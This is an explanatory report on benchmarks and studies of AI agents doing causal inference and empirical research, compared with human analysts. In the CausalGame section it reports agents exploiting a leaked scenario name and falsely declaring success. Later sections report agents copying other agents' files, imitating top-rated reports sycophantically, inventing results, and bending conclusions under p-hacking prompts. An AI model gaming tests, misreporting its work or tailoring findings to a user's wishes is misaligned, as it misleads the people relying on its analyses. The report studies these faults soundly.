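GPT-5.3 chose the right design in 81% of cases but got every detail right in only 38%. Part of this gap comes from 28 regression discontinuity questions in which it chose the right design but gave the effect at the cutoff the wrong technical name, which need not change the calculation. Ignoring that mistake would raise the share with every detail right to 54%, if those answers had no other errors. Most of the wrong designs came from 24 questions about home visits to infants, in which GPT-5.3 mistook an observational study for a randomised trial and did not adjust for any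 variables.

Errors in the choice of variables matter more than a wrong name. GPT-5.3 left out necessary control variables in 42 cases. In a question about parliamentary gender quotas and health spending, for example, it adjusted for nothing, while the reference answer adjusted for five country characteristics, including level of democracy and oil income. In a study of whether having sisters affects men's views on gender roles, GPT-5.3 also missed the instrument the original researchers had used, the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random. It compared men with more and fewer sisters instead.

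Many of these faults were not apparent from the final estimates. About 83% of the estimates fell within the reference answer's 95% interval, although most of the specifications contained an error. In the adjustment questions, the typical estimate was within 4% of the reference even though the design was usually wrong. An organisation that checked only the final numbers would overestimate the agent's reliability, and might not find out until it gave the agent a problem where the missing controls mattered.

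Sawarni and colleagues accept only one specification per question as the reference answer. They point out that several may be defensible, so some answers that differ from the reference may be reasonable.

Even so, *CauSciBench*, by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, also found that control variables were a main source of error. On data from real studies, OpenAI's o3 identified the outcome correctly 95% of the time and the treatment 83%, but the controls only 52%. The much weaker GPT-4o mini scored 49% on controls, so using a better model barely helped with this step. Both models date from 2025 or earlier.

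*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a larger collection of 744 social science studies. The models had to reason, without a causal graph, about policy interventions and the assumptions needed to identify their effects. Leading models struggled, but a system of several cooperating agents did significantly better.

### What simulated data can and cannot show

The true effect is rarely known in real studies, so researchers can only compare an agent's estimate with somebody else's. In a simulation the true effect is known, so Leban and colleagues can say that an interval is too narrow or that a model should have abstained, not just that the model disagreed with a published paper. Models may also have seen the published studies in the other benchmarks during training.

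But success on simulated data may not carry over to real studies. Acharya and colleagues scored GPT-5 mini's choice of method out of 100. It averaged 82 on both simulated data and textbook examples, but 54 on real studies, which had more variables, messier records and more complicated designs. CausalDS is more demanding than those simulations, so the drop from CausalDS to real data might be smaller, but Astra's 96% may still not hold for a hospital's own records.

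CausalDS also doesn't test whether agents can identify causal relations without being told them, which may be the hardest part of the work. Its stories state every causal relation, including the hidden ones. The irrigation story, for example, says that subsoil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion and that nobody measured it. A real agricultural dataset would have no column for permeability, so the analyst would have to know enough about soil to think of it. Near-perfect scores on recovering the graph therefore show only that agents can extract it from a description.

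The measurement noise is also unusually orderly. Each noisy column depends on only one underlying variable, and some rows contain the true values. In a hospital, staff might record severity more carefully for patients who are doing badly, so the errors would depend on the outcome. There might also be no accurate records to check against.

Simulation also cannot show how often an agent will be asked a question that the data cannot answer, because the designers choose that share. Published research is no guide either. In the studies and benchmarks that Leban and colleagues used to set their mix of tasks, 99.6% of the effects were identifiable, presumably because researchers seldom publish questions they could not answer. An agent that abstains on half of the unanswerable questions it gets would give 25 unsupported answers in every 1,000 analyses if 5% of a hospital's questions were unanswerable,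 and 150 if 30% were.

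## Can AI agents find causes by running experiments?

The best agents of 2026 can usually find and fix a single fault in a simulated system by experimenting on it. They almost never repair a system with two independent faults, and they often recommend a working fix without explaining it correctly. On the hardest test below, a short script fixes nearly as many systems as the best agent.

### What experiments solve and what they add

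In the hospital example, doctors treated the sickest patients first, so comparing treated and untreated patients was misleading. If a coin flip decides who gets the treatment, severity no longer affects the choice, and any difference in recovery beyond chance is the treatment's effect. This works even if nobody has measured severity or thought of it. An experiment can also show which of two things causes the other. For example, if the treatment makes patients sicker, the treated group will be sicker than the untreated group a week later.

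But an experimenter has to decide what to vary, in which direction, by how much and when to stop. Suppose a failing factory has 25 controls with four alternative settings each. There are 100 ways to change one control and 4,800 ways to change two. Changing many controls at once tests more changes per experiment, but makes it hard to tell which one made the difference.

### A machine with four objects

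Developmental psychologists study this skill with a "blicket detector", a machine that switches on when the right objects are on it. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave a version with four objects to adults and to six language models. In the models' trials, two objects mattered, and the rule was either that one of them was enough to start the machine or that both were needed. Participants tested any combinations they liked, then identified the objects that mattered and the rule.

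A player starts with 32 possible explanations, and each on-or-off result can at best halve them, so even a perfect experimenter needs about five tests. The "both" rule takes longer to find because no object turns the machine on by itself. When a pair turns it on, the player still has to check whether one of the two would have been enough. Adults ran 9.6 tests on average under this rule and 6.4 under the other.

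| Fully correct answers | Both objects needed | Either object enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on the "both" rule. Samiei and colleagues say that even strong models generally remain below the top human players on this rule, but they defined top players as those with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them.

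Most of the other models had the same trouble as people with the "both" rule. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study that found this bias in earlier models too. In the paper's own experiments, the rule could change partway through. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fixed plan to test single objects, then test combinations, then review the evidence and verify the conclusion. They also added a monitor that checked for signs that the old rule had stopped working. The plan accounted for 94% of the resulting gain in accuracy, but it was the monitor that kept the model from settling on the outdated rule.

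### Twenty-five controls and fifteen experiments

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) sets a much larger problem. In the repair part of the benchmark, the agent is given a simulated system, such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward, whose output has dropped. It has about 25 controls, 26 measurable signals and 15 experiments. It can measure 400 units as they currently run, or change any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400. Some controls act on the cause of the problem, while others only relieve symptoms, do harm or do nothing.

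In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at about 12 pulses a day, below the best setting of 25.6. The shortfall locks up nutrients and damages the leaves. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield only because both depend on when the crop was planted. Setting irrigation to 25.6 raises a typical unit's yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

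The agent recommends a fix, and the simulator computes how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

benefit = (output with this fix − output with no fix) / (output with the best fix − output with no fix)

A fix passes if it scores 0.9 or above. If the best possible yield in the greenhouse is 1,040, the agent has to reach about 1,005, so it needs roughly the right dose as well as the right control.

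The agent also has to explain the fault by naming a signal that tracks the hidden cause, listing the signals that correlate with output only through a confounder, and stating the direction in which each effective control works. ACED accepts an answer only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

GPT-6 Astra's answers passed both checks in 43% of the 54 systems used to compare models, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%, averaged over three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model scored below 4%.

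### One cause or two

The benchmark has nine types of system, and each type misleads agents in a different way if they pick a fix from correlations without testing it. The table shows how often the fix alone passed.

| What makes the system difficult | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal seems causal because of a confounder | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| The records leave out some units | 58% | 56% | 50% |
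| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| One control improves the reported output but not the true one | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Too low and too high a dose both fail | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Two independent causes | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

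Opus's figures come from one run on all 540 systems, and the other models' figures come from three runs on the 54. Astra's 6% is therefore one success in 18 attempts.

The last two types both need two separate repairs, because the systems with subgroups also contain a second cause. Opus worked out the exact subgroup policy three times but left out the fix for the other cause each time. The GPT-6 models can combine controls, as their results on the seventh type show, but in that type neither control does much alone. When there are two independent causes, the first repair brings a real improvement, which may lead an agent to stop there. If a hospital's recovery rate had dropped for two reasons, an agent could fix only one of them and still appear to have succeeded.

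### Where investigations stop

Because the simulator can score any combination of settings, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues could check every experiment to see how close the agent had come. These are the shares of systems in which a model reached each stage in its first run:

| Stage | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
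| Tested an effective control alone | 94% | 91% | 59% | 67% | 67% | 57% |
| Tested it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% | 63% | 59% | 54% |
| Ran a working fix | 50% | 44% | 39% | 33% | 15% | 6% |
| Recommended a working fix | 50% | 50% | 39% | 33% | 15% | 2% |
| Also explained it correctly | 41% | 43% | 17% | 11% | 4% | 2% |

The GPT-6 models nearly always find a control that matters, but then often miss the right dose or a second control. Opus more often fails at the start, because it never tests an effective control alone or tests it only in the wrong direction. When agents have run a working fix, they recommend it 95% of the time.

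Agents have more trouble explaining a fix than finding one. Only 55% of working fixes came with a correct explanation, although the standard is strict. In a system with one effective control, an explanation fails if it names the wrong signal for the hidden cause. The gap still matters to anyone reviewing an agent's work, because a working fix is weak evidence that the agent understood the fault. Without that understanding, it is hard to predict when the fix will stop working.

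### A script that does almost as well

Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues also wrote a simple procedure, limited to the same number of experiments as the models. It measures the system once, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with output, tests the top three in both directions, and then searches for the best dose of the best one or two. It fixed 51% of the 54 systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. On all 540 systems, it fixed 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Opus. Choosing controls and doses at random fixed 13% of the 54 systems.

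Correlation is a poor basis for choosing a fix in these systems, but it produces a useful shortlist, and experiments can then rule out the misleading entries. The script never repaired a system with two causes or a hidden subgroup, and it explained the mechanism poorly. Even so, a company that wants to know whether an agent investigates faults well should run a script like this first.

The comparison slightly favors the script, which keeps all its data in memory, while an agent sees only its latest result and its own notes unless it writes code to retrieve the stored data. When Astra could see the full conversation history, it fixed 65% of the systems, well above the script's rate, but this result comes from a single run.

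### How much the scores vary

That gain from memory should be read with some caution, because results vary a good deal between runs. In three runs on the same 54 systems, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers passed both checks in 43%, 22% and 31% of them. Nothing about the set-up had changed, yet by the usual statistical test, two equivalent runs would differ as much as the first two did only about 3 times in 1,000.

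Full history raised Astra's acceptance rate to 56%, from 41% in its first ordinary run. Its other two ordinary runs scored 48% and 39%, so the improvement is probably real but perhaps smaller than 15 points. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, rose from 4% to 19%. Opus fixed more systems with full history but explained hardly any more of them, and Sol and Haiku did not clearly improve. Opus's acceptance rate rose from 17% to 30% with 30 experiments instead of 15.

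### When someone else asks the question

In the second part of ACED, the agent gets a yes/no question, such as whether one variable affects another. It still has to request data or experiments, and it has four turns to answer. Nine of 17 models scored at least 96% on these questions with at least one version of the agent software.

Harder questions require a complete list of causes, or a decision such as which treatment improves one outcome without harming another. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% to 94% on these questions with their best software, but a conventional algorithm that focuses its experiments on the quantity named in the question scored 96%.

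Gemini 3.1 Pro scored near the top here but fixed almost none of the failing systems. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, scored between 41% and 77% on the harder questions, depending on the software around it. Those scores partly reflect how well each model works within a four-turn limit. Still, Gemini's results show that a model that answers causal questions well can be poor at working out which ones to ask. A person who narrows "why is output down?" to "does irrigation frequency affect yield?" may have done the hardest part of the investigation.

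### Good predictions from a wrong graph

A model can also predict correctly without understanding the system. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on invented crystals with three to seven linked properties. An agent sees a few measurements, adjusts the properties of one crystal, then must predict the resonance frequency of another and state the causal graph.

With six properties and only observations to work from, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its graphs scored 0.47 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing and invented arrows. When it could also run experiments, its prediction accuracy fell to 80% but its graph score rose to 0.80.

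This can happen because predicting the frequency requires only the equation for frequency. Suppose frequency depends on temperature and radiation, and radiation also heats the crystal. An agent that doesn't know about the heating can still predict the frequency of any crystal whose temperature and radiation it can read. But it will be wrong about what happens when someone turns up the radiation.

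Who chooses the experiments also seems to matter. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the results of well-chosen experiments instead of letting it run its own, its predictions on four-property crystals improved from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse. In the blicket study, 69% of adults who ran their own tests under the "both" rule identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests.

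The agents in CausaLab left about half of their experiments unused, whether they succeeded or failed. In failed runs, the final answer often contradicted data the agent had collected. Making GPT-5 mini check its answer against the data raised its accuracy on four-property crystals from 48% to 60%. That is about six more correct answers out of 50, so some of the gain may be luck, but the check adds very little work.

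Larger systems are still harder. GPT-5.2's prediction accuracy fell to 64% with seven properties. The drop was much steeper for the older GPT-4o, which recovered every three-variable graph in a simulated chemistry task but only 15% of those with ten (Chen, Anumasa and colleagues, 2025, *Auto-Bench*).

### When only the survivors report back

Experiments do not remove bias if their results are a biased sample. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent designs drones by dividing armour among seven parts. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches, but it sees the damage only on those that return. It then submits one design, which the simulator tests on 1,000 drones.

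In one set of scenarios, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone. Storms break some antennas, and those drones survive more often, so the returning drones tend to have damaged antennas. Armouring the antenna, the natural response, increases losses. In the other set, drones that fly low fail more often because electromagnetic interference happens to be strongest there. *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), led by MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, compares this to 1850s London, where William Farr concluded that altitude protected people from cholera. The real cause was contaminated water in low-lying areas.

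Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 30 models, averaging 68.0% survival, compared with 49% for submitting the initial design unchanged and 78% to 85% for the best possible designs. More reasoning did not help; GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its ordinary reasoning setting and 65.4% at its highest. The language models that graded the agents' reports gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5–7% of sessions. However, none of the models tested is as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

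Small samples add to the difficulty. Ten equal batches contain 20 drones each, so a design with a true survival rate of 70% will often score 60% or 80%. In one session, Opus 4.5 reached 70% with almost no antenna armour, a near-ideal setting, then added more armour there and submitted a worse design. In about one in ten sessions of the antenna scenarios, the agent abandoned a good antenna setting this way. An agent that knew why the antenna mattered would have had a reason to keep the setting.

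The final tests support this. Among designs that had scored 75% to 85% in the trial batches, those with a correct causal explanation scored 3 points higher on the 1,000 drones than in the trials. The rest scored 4.5 points lower, as one would expect if their good trial results were partly luck.

An early version of the software revealed the scenario's name, and some agents used it as a shortcut. Survival was 18.5 points higher on average when they did. With GLM-5.1, it rose from 66% to 94%, above the stated optimum, so those trials may not be comparable with the rest. The main results come from a corrected version. In 39 sessions, agents also declared success for designs that had fallen well short of the target, so an agent's own report is not enough to establish that its experiments worked.

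### Does it matter that expertise is useless in these tests?

ACED assigns the role of each control at random. Irrigation may cause the problem in one greenhouse and be irrelevant in another, so knowing about plants doesn't help, and it may hurt if it leads an agent to use its few experiments on the controls that usually matter. One can object that this removes a language model's main advantage, its wide causal knowledge. A real agronomist would consider some of the 25 controls more likely causes than others.

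The objection is reasonable, and it applies more to some models than others. Reliable knowledge about which controls matter would probably help Opus, which tested an effective control on its own in only 59% of systems. It would help GPT-6 Astra less, since Astra already did so in 94% and still ran a working fix in only half. Expertise might also suggest the right dose or a second cause, but when a fault needs investigating, the usual explanations have often already failed. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues propose a fairer test for future work, using systems in which expertise narrows the search without revealing the answer.

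In other ways, the simulations are easier than real investigations. The agent gets a complete list of controls, its measurements contain no errors, and nothing changes over time. A failed experiment harms no one, whereas a hospital could not try 15 treatment combinations on 400 patients each just to see what happened. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues did not test people on ACED, so its scores do not show whether an experienced engineer with the same 15 experiments would do better.

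## How do AI agents compare with human researchers on whole causal studies?

When AI agents carry out a whole study, from choosing a method to writing up the result, their estimates are usually close to those of human researchers and less often extreme. AI reviewers preferred the agents' work in one comparison and the humans' work in another. These findings don't show who is more accurate, because nobody knows the true effects in real studies, unlike in simulated benchmarks. Agents also tend to overlook the same problems as each other, and some will change their conclusion if the user pushes for a different one.

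### How much human researchers disagree

Competent researchers often reach different answers from the same data. In a many-analyst study, the organisers give independent teams one dataset and one question, then compare the results. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known 2018 example in which 29 teams examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In a 2022 study, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

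A third project gave six questions about a financial market to 164 teams. It involved 343 researchers and took the equivalent of 27 years of work, according to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026). The spread between the teams' estimates was about as large as the typical standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary by chance from one sample to another. Someone who read only one team's paper would therefore have missed a source of uncertainty about as large as the one that paper reported.

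Most of these differences come from reasonable choices, such as whom to exclude, how to measure the outcome and what to adjust for. Researchers' opinions may also play a part, but the evidence is mixed. Bertran and colleagues say that teams' prior beliefs had little connection with their results in the soccer and immigration studies. However, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science* cites a later analysis of the immigration study in which researchers' views on immigration predicted their methods and conclusions.

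An agent that disagrees with one published estimate has therefore not necessarily made a mistake. It makes more sense to compare many runs of an agent with the results of many human teams.

### A task for economists and agents

In 2026, Serafin Grundl, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, compared AI agents with human researchers on tasks that 146 research teams had done. The question was how eligibility for DACA, a programme that lets some immigrants who arrived in the US as children work legally, affects full-time employment. *When AI Beats Economists* (2026), a blog post by the assessment software company RM Compare, describes three versions of the task. In the first, teams designed their own study. In the second, they had to use a given research design but made the other choices themselves. In the third, they also received cleaned data and detailed instructions.

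The agents were GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex running in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, their median estimates were generally similar to the human teams'. Repeated runs of the same model gave a wide range of estimates, sometimes with opposite signs, but the human teams produced more extreme estimates.

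Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, suggests this could mean that the agents hallucinated less than the people did. That is plausible, because a wild estimate is more likely to be a mistake than a discovery. But a hundred runs of one model would probably resemble each other more than 146 separate teams do, even if the model were no more accurate than the people.

In the hospital example, a hundred agents that all compared the raw recovery rates would agree that the treatment does harm. A statistician who adjusted for severity would look like an outlier but be right. RM Compare makes a similar point about Grundl's later tasks. Once the instructions fixed the research design, the agents built very similar datasets and their estimates drew closer together, but that agreement is reassuring only if the design is sound.

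### What a ranking by AI reviewers shows

Grundl also had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 review the work. Each model reviewed the same 300 groups of four submissions, one by a human team and one by each of the three agents. For each group, it read the code and write-ups and ranked the submissions. All three reviewers produced the same average ranking, with GPT-5.4 first, GPT-5.3-Codex second, Opus 4.6 third and the human researchers last.

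Simple favouritism does not explain the result, although two of the reviewers judged their own model's work. Opus 4.6 ranked itself below both OpenAI models, and Gemini had no entry.

The three reviewers, all language models, may still share a bias towards neatly organised code, long lists of robustness checks and reports that follow the instructions closely, which agents produce easily. A reviewer with access to the code can also spot real faults, such as a missing control variable, so the ranking has some value, but it cannot show that the higher-ranked estimates are nearer the truth. Economists could rank a sample of the submissions without knowing who wrote them. Researchers could also plant known errors in some submissions and see whether the AI reviewers mark them down.

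### Agents' papers against published ones

In another tournament, an AI judge strongly preferred the human work. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE), run by the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich, has agents write complete economics papers using public data. The judge, Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite model, compares pairs of papers, matching the agents' papers against one another and against papers from top economics journals. It is instructed to reward new questions and credible identification, even when the paper finds no effect, and to penalise weak designs and failed checks.

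In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) collected the results in April 2026 for 981 AI papers and 41 human ones. The human papers averaged 1743 and the AI papers 1263 on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players. By the usual Elo formula, a paper with the average human rating would beat one with the average AI rating about 94% of the time.

This is compatible with Grundl's result because the human competitors were very different. Papers in top journals have been through selection and revision, while Grundl's human teams all worked on an assigned question. APE's agents also have to produce a paper whose question interests the judge. The tournament shows that AI judges don't always favour AI work, but Zampa notes that the judge may have been trained on the published papers or earlier drafts.

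### Do agents do better on well-studied topics?

Zampa used the APE results to test whether agents write better papers on subjects that economists have already covered heavily. He converted the summary of each paper into a list of numbers, so that a program could measure how similar it was to 1.67 million other economics abstracts. A paper's support in the literature is an average over its 100 nearest neighbours:

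support = (1/100) × Σ exp((similarity − 1) / τ)

Identical abstracts have a similarity of 1, and τ controls how quickly a neighbour's weight falls as similarity decreases. With τ = 0.1, an identical abstract has a weight of 1, one with a similarity of 0.9 has a weight of 0.37, and one with a similarity of 0.8 has a weight of 0.14. A paper on a crowded topic therefore gets a high score.

An increase of one standard deviation in this score was associated with 45 more Elo points among AI papers (95% interval 7 to 83) and 11 more among human papers (−34 to 56). Zampa suggests that agents work better where their training data contain more examples to follow.

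The evidence for this is thin. There were only 41 human papers, and the interval for their rating includes the agents' 45 points, so the Elo figures alone don't show that people and agents differ. But the difference was statistically significant on a rating that subtracts a margin for uncertainty. The judge might also just prefer familiar topics, although Zampa points out that this should have helped the human papers too.

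The effect is also modest. An extra 45 points would raise a paper's chance of beating an equally rated one from 50% to about 56%, while human papers lead AI papers by 480 points on average. Even if Zampa is right, agents' papers on familiar topics would still be rated far below the published ones.

### What made 150 agents disagree

Gao and Xiao looked more closely at why agents reach different answers. They adapted the finance project for 150 Claude Code agents, 100 using Sonnet 4.6 and 50 using Opus 4.6. Each agent received ten years of trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the US stock market, and had to estimate how six features of the market had changed. The full experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

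These questions were about trends rather than causes, so the experiment provides little evidence about causal reasoning. But it shows what agents do when a question leaves some choices to them. The spread in the table is the interquartile range, the width of the range that contains the middle half of the estimates.

| What changed | Median change per year | Spread, all agents | Most influential choice | Spread among agents that chose alike |
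|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 points | Keep or ignore plus and minus signs | 1.45 to 2.73 |
| Quoted gap between buying and selling prices | −6.21% | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 0.003 to 0.11 |
| Realised gap | 4.75% | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 1.26 to 3.26 |
| Trading volume | 5.84% | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Volatility | 3.08% | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 0.005 to 0.12 |
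| Effect of a trade on the price | −10.31% | 10.34 | Type of measure | 1.35 to 2.59 |

The last row's final range leaves out six agents that used an unusual measure.

Trading volume is the clearest case. Agents that measured it in dollars found that it rose by about 6.1% a year, while those that measured it in shares found that it fell by about 4.6%. Both can be true if the price per share rose. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so a reader of a single report would have had no warning that the answer depended on the unit. The question was ambiguous, so more data would not have resolved the disagreement.

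Methods also varied by model. All the Opus agents measured market efficiency with variance ratios, while 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, another way of testing whether past price movements predict later ones. Gao and Xiao then gave the task to 35 OpenAI Codex agents, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. Their volume estimates had a spread of only 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. Someone who used only Codex would have seen near-agreement and might not have realised that the question had two answers.

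### The approach that no Claude agent tried

All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line to the data, whereas 58% of the human teams in the original project worked with relative changes from one period to the next. The instructions may be part of the reason, since they asked for an average change per year, which suggests a trend line. Still, because all the agents made the same choice, their results could not show how much the answers depended on it.

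Alizadeh and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about how varied agents' methods are. They gave the immigration question to Claude Code (using Opus 4.7) and Codex (using GPT-5.5). Each agent did the study 20 times, and the researchers compared these runs with 20 teams drawn at random from the 73 human teams. Most runs and teams tried several statistical models, so the percentages below give each run or team equal weight.

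| | Statistical models estimated | Immigration reduces support | No significant effect | Immigration increases support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 human teams | 342 | 22.1% | 58.5% | 19.4% |
| Codex, 20 runs | 359 | 23.4% | 60.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Code, 20 runs | 1,058 | 19.3% | 76.8% | 3.8% |

Codex's results look much like the human teams'. Claude Code tried about three times as many statistical models, which Alizadeh and colleagues count as greater diversity, but its answers varied less than the humans' and it hardly ever found a significant positive effect.

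Human teams combined six survey questions into a single scale of support for social policy in various ways, often guided by theory. Both agents tended to use a more uniform set of questions, and their estimates varied less. Using models from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee two independent analyses.

### Peer review and imitation

Feedback from AI reviewers did little to bring the agents' estimates closer together. Gao and Xiao had two AI reviewers rate and comment on each of the 150 reports, and the agents then revised their work. Although 42% of the agents changed at least one measure, the spread of estimates changed by less than 11% on every question. Across all six questions, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

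This is probably because most of the questions had no single best method. A reviewer can find weaknesses in counting either shares or dollars, so an agent that responds to criticism may just replace one reasonable choice with another.

Next, each agent read the five highest-rated reports and revised its work again. Among agents using the same kind of measure, the spread of estimates now fell by 80–99% where they converged. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratios used in the top reports.

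The changes in how agents measured trading volume suggest that they were copying the top reports rather than being persuaded by them. Of the agents that had counted dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the top reports had made a good case for one unit, most of the switches should have been towards it. Gao and Xiao think the cause is probably sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what others seem to want. The set-up may have encouraged this, since agents told to read the best-rated reports and then revise their own could easily take that as a hint to follow them.

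In trial runs that did not isolate agents from one another, some also copied results from other agents' files, which they had found on their own. An organisation that wants several independent analyses should therefore keep the agents apart until each has submitted its answer. Even then, agreement between copies of one model is weaker evidence than agreement between separate research teams.

### Prompts that ask for a particular answer

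A user can also steer the result. Bertran and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models from 2025, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba. They used three datasets: the soccer data, a US election survey, and a randomised trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down. The instructions specified the quantity to estimate and left the other choices to the agents. Some prompts were neutral, others called the hypothesis plausible or implausible, and two asked the agent to look for evidence supporting it. The stronger of these two encouraged the agent to keep trying analyses until one supported the hypothesis, a practice known as p-hacking.

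Compared with the sceptical prompt, the strongest prompt raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by 34 percentage points on the election survey and by 66 points on the programming trial. The second gap is striking because the trial was randomised, which removes confounding. However, an analyst can still choose how to handle missing data or outliers, or draw a conclusion that the results do not support.

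A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected 34% of them for faults such as invented results or estimating the wrong quantity. It rejected 57% of runs with the strongest prompt and 23% of runs with the neutral one. The prompt still affected the conclusions of the runs that passed, so this kind of audit reduces the problem but does not solve it. Someone could still run a hundred analyses, keep those that pass and publish the one they like best. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to disclose their prompts and report the whole range of results.

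Telling the agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made much less difference than asking them to support it. Alizadeh and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models. Suggesting a prior opinion changed some of the agents' methods but did not meaningfully change their estimates or conclusions. Explicitly asking for confirmation substantially changed Claude Code's written conclusions, but its estimates did not change as much. The same request hardly affected Codex.

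This kind of error is relatively easy to catch. Before the analysis starts, a hospital could set a rule for what counts as support, for example that at least four of six estimates must be significant and point in the same direction. A program could then check the agent's conclusion against the rule. But this check would not help if the agent had skewed the estimates themselves.

### Reproducing published results

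Agents are good at repeating a published analysis when they have the original code. Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 estimates from a 2014 paper on immigration and social policy. With the original code, both matched all the estimates in every run. With only the description of the methods, Claude Code got both the direction and the level of significance right 69% of the time and Codex 78%, but exact matches were very rare.

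Most of the remaining errors came from gaps in the paper. For instance, it left out how the researchers had treated survey respondents whose income was recorded as 999,996, which meant "no answer". The agents had to guess, and their guesses varied between runs. A misprint in one of the tables also caused a mismatch in every run, even when the agents had the code.

Judging whether a study is reproducible may be harder than repeating it with working code. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of teams on this task in quantitative social science. People working with AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams working without AI.

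A result that can be reproduced may still be wrong. In the second part of their study, Gao and Xiao had agents reproduce the main estimates of ten papers from a leading management journal, then test how much each result depended on the original researchers' choices. One agent listed the possible choices, another rejected the invalid ones before seeing any estimates, a third ran the remaining combinations, and a fourth checked the code. The process cost $28 to $96 per paper.

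The agents reproduced all ten results, but some of the papers' conclusions did not hold up. In one paper, the researchers had calculated the uncertainty as if each unit had received the treatment independently, when whole areas had received it together. Correcting this raised the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.15, so the result was no longer significant. In five of the papers, the researchers wrote that a check supported the result, but their own data did not support this claim. Published human work is therefore an imperfect standard for judging agents.

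The agents' verdicts can't be treated as the correct answers either. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the whole procedure, it reached the same overall verdict on only six of the ten papers. For one study, none of the 180 valid combinations was significant under the test that the original agents had chosen, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose another test, and 38% of its combinations supported the conclusion. On another paper, it did not propose a control that the original agents had always included, and support for the conclusion was 46%, compared with 10% in the original analysis.

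### Who caught the agents' errors first?

Gao and Xiao also recorded their agents' mistakes in these ten assessments. The agents that checked the code found five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and 41 other major problems. For example, two agents made mistakes that would have produced believable numbers. One called an invalid procedure a randomisation test. The other built a placebo test, which should find no effect if the method is sound, in a way that let the real effect influence the result.

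According to Gao and Xiao, the machine checks found the substantive errors before people reviewed the same work, which is a success for having separate agents check each other.

But the record does not show that the agents were better reviewers than people. People reviewed the set-up before each run and the reports at the end, while the checking agents had to approve the code before anyone relied on its results, so the agents had the first chance to find coding errors. Nobody tested whether people would have found the same errors in the uncorrected code. The record also omits any mistakes that both missed. A fair comparison would require giving the same flawed analyses to econometricians and agents separately, with some errors planted in advance so that researchers could count how many each group missed.

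## Can training, tools and proof checkers close the remaining gaps?

Training and software can remove many of the errors described so far. They help most with reasoning from a causal graph and least with choosing the graph. Training small models on causal problems makes them much better at similar ones, identification software applies the rules without mistakes, and a proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions. But somebody still has to supply the facts these methods need, such as when the hospital's staff recorded severity.

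### Practice on generated problems

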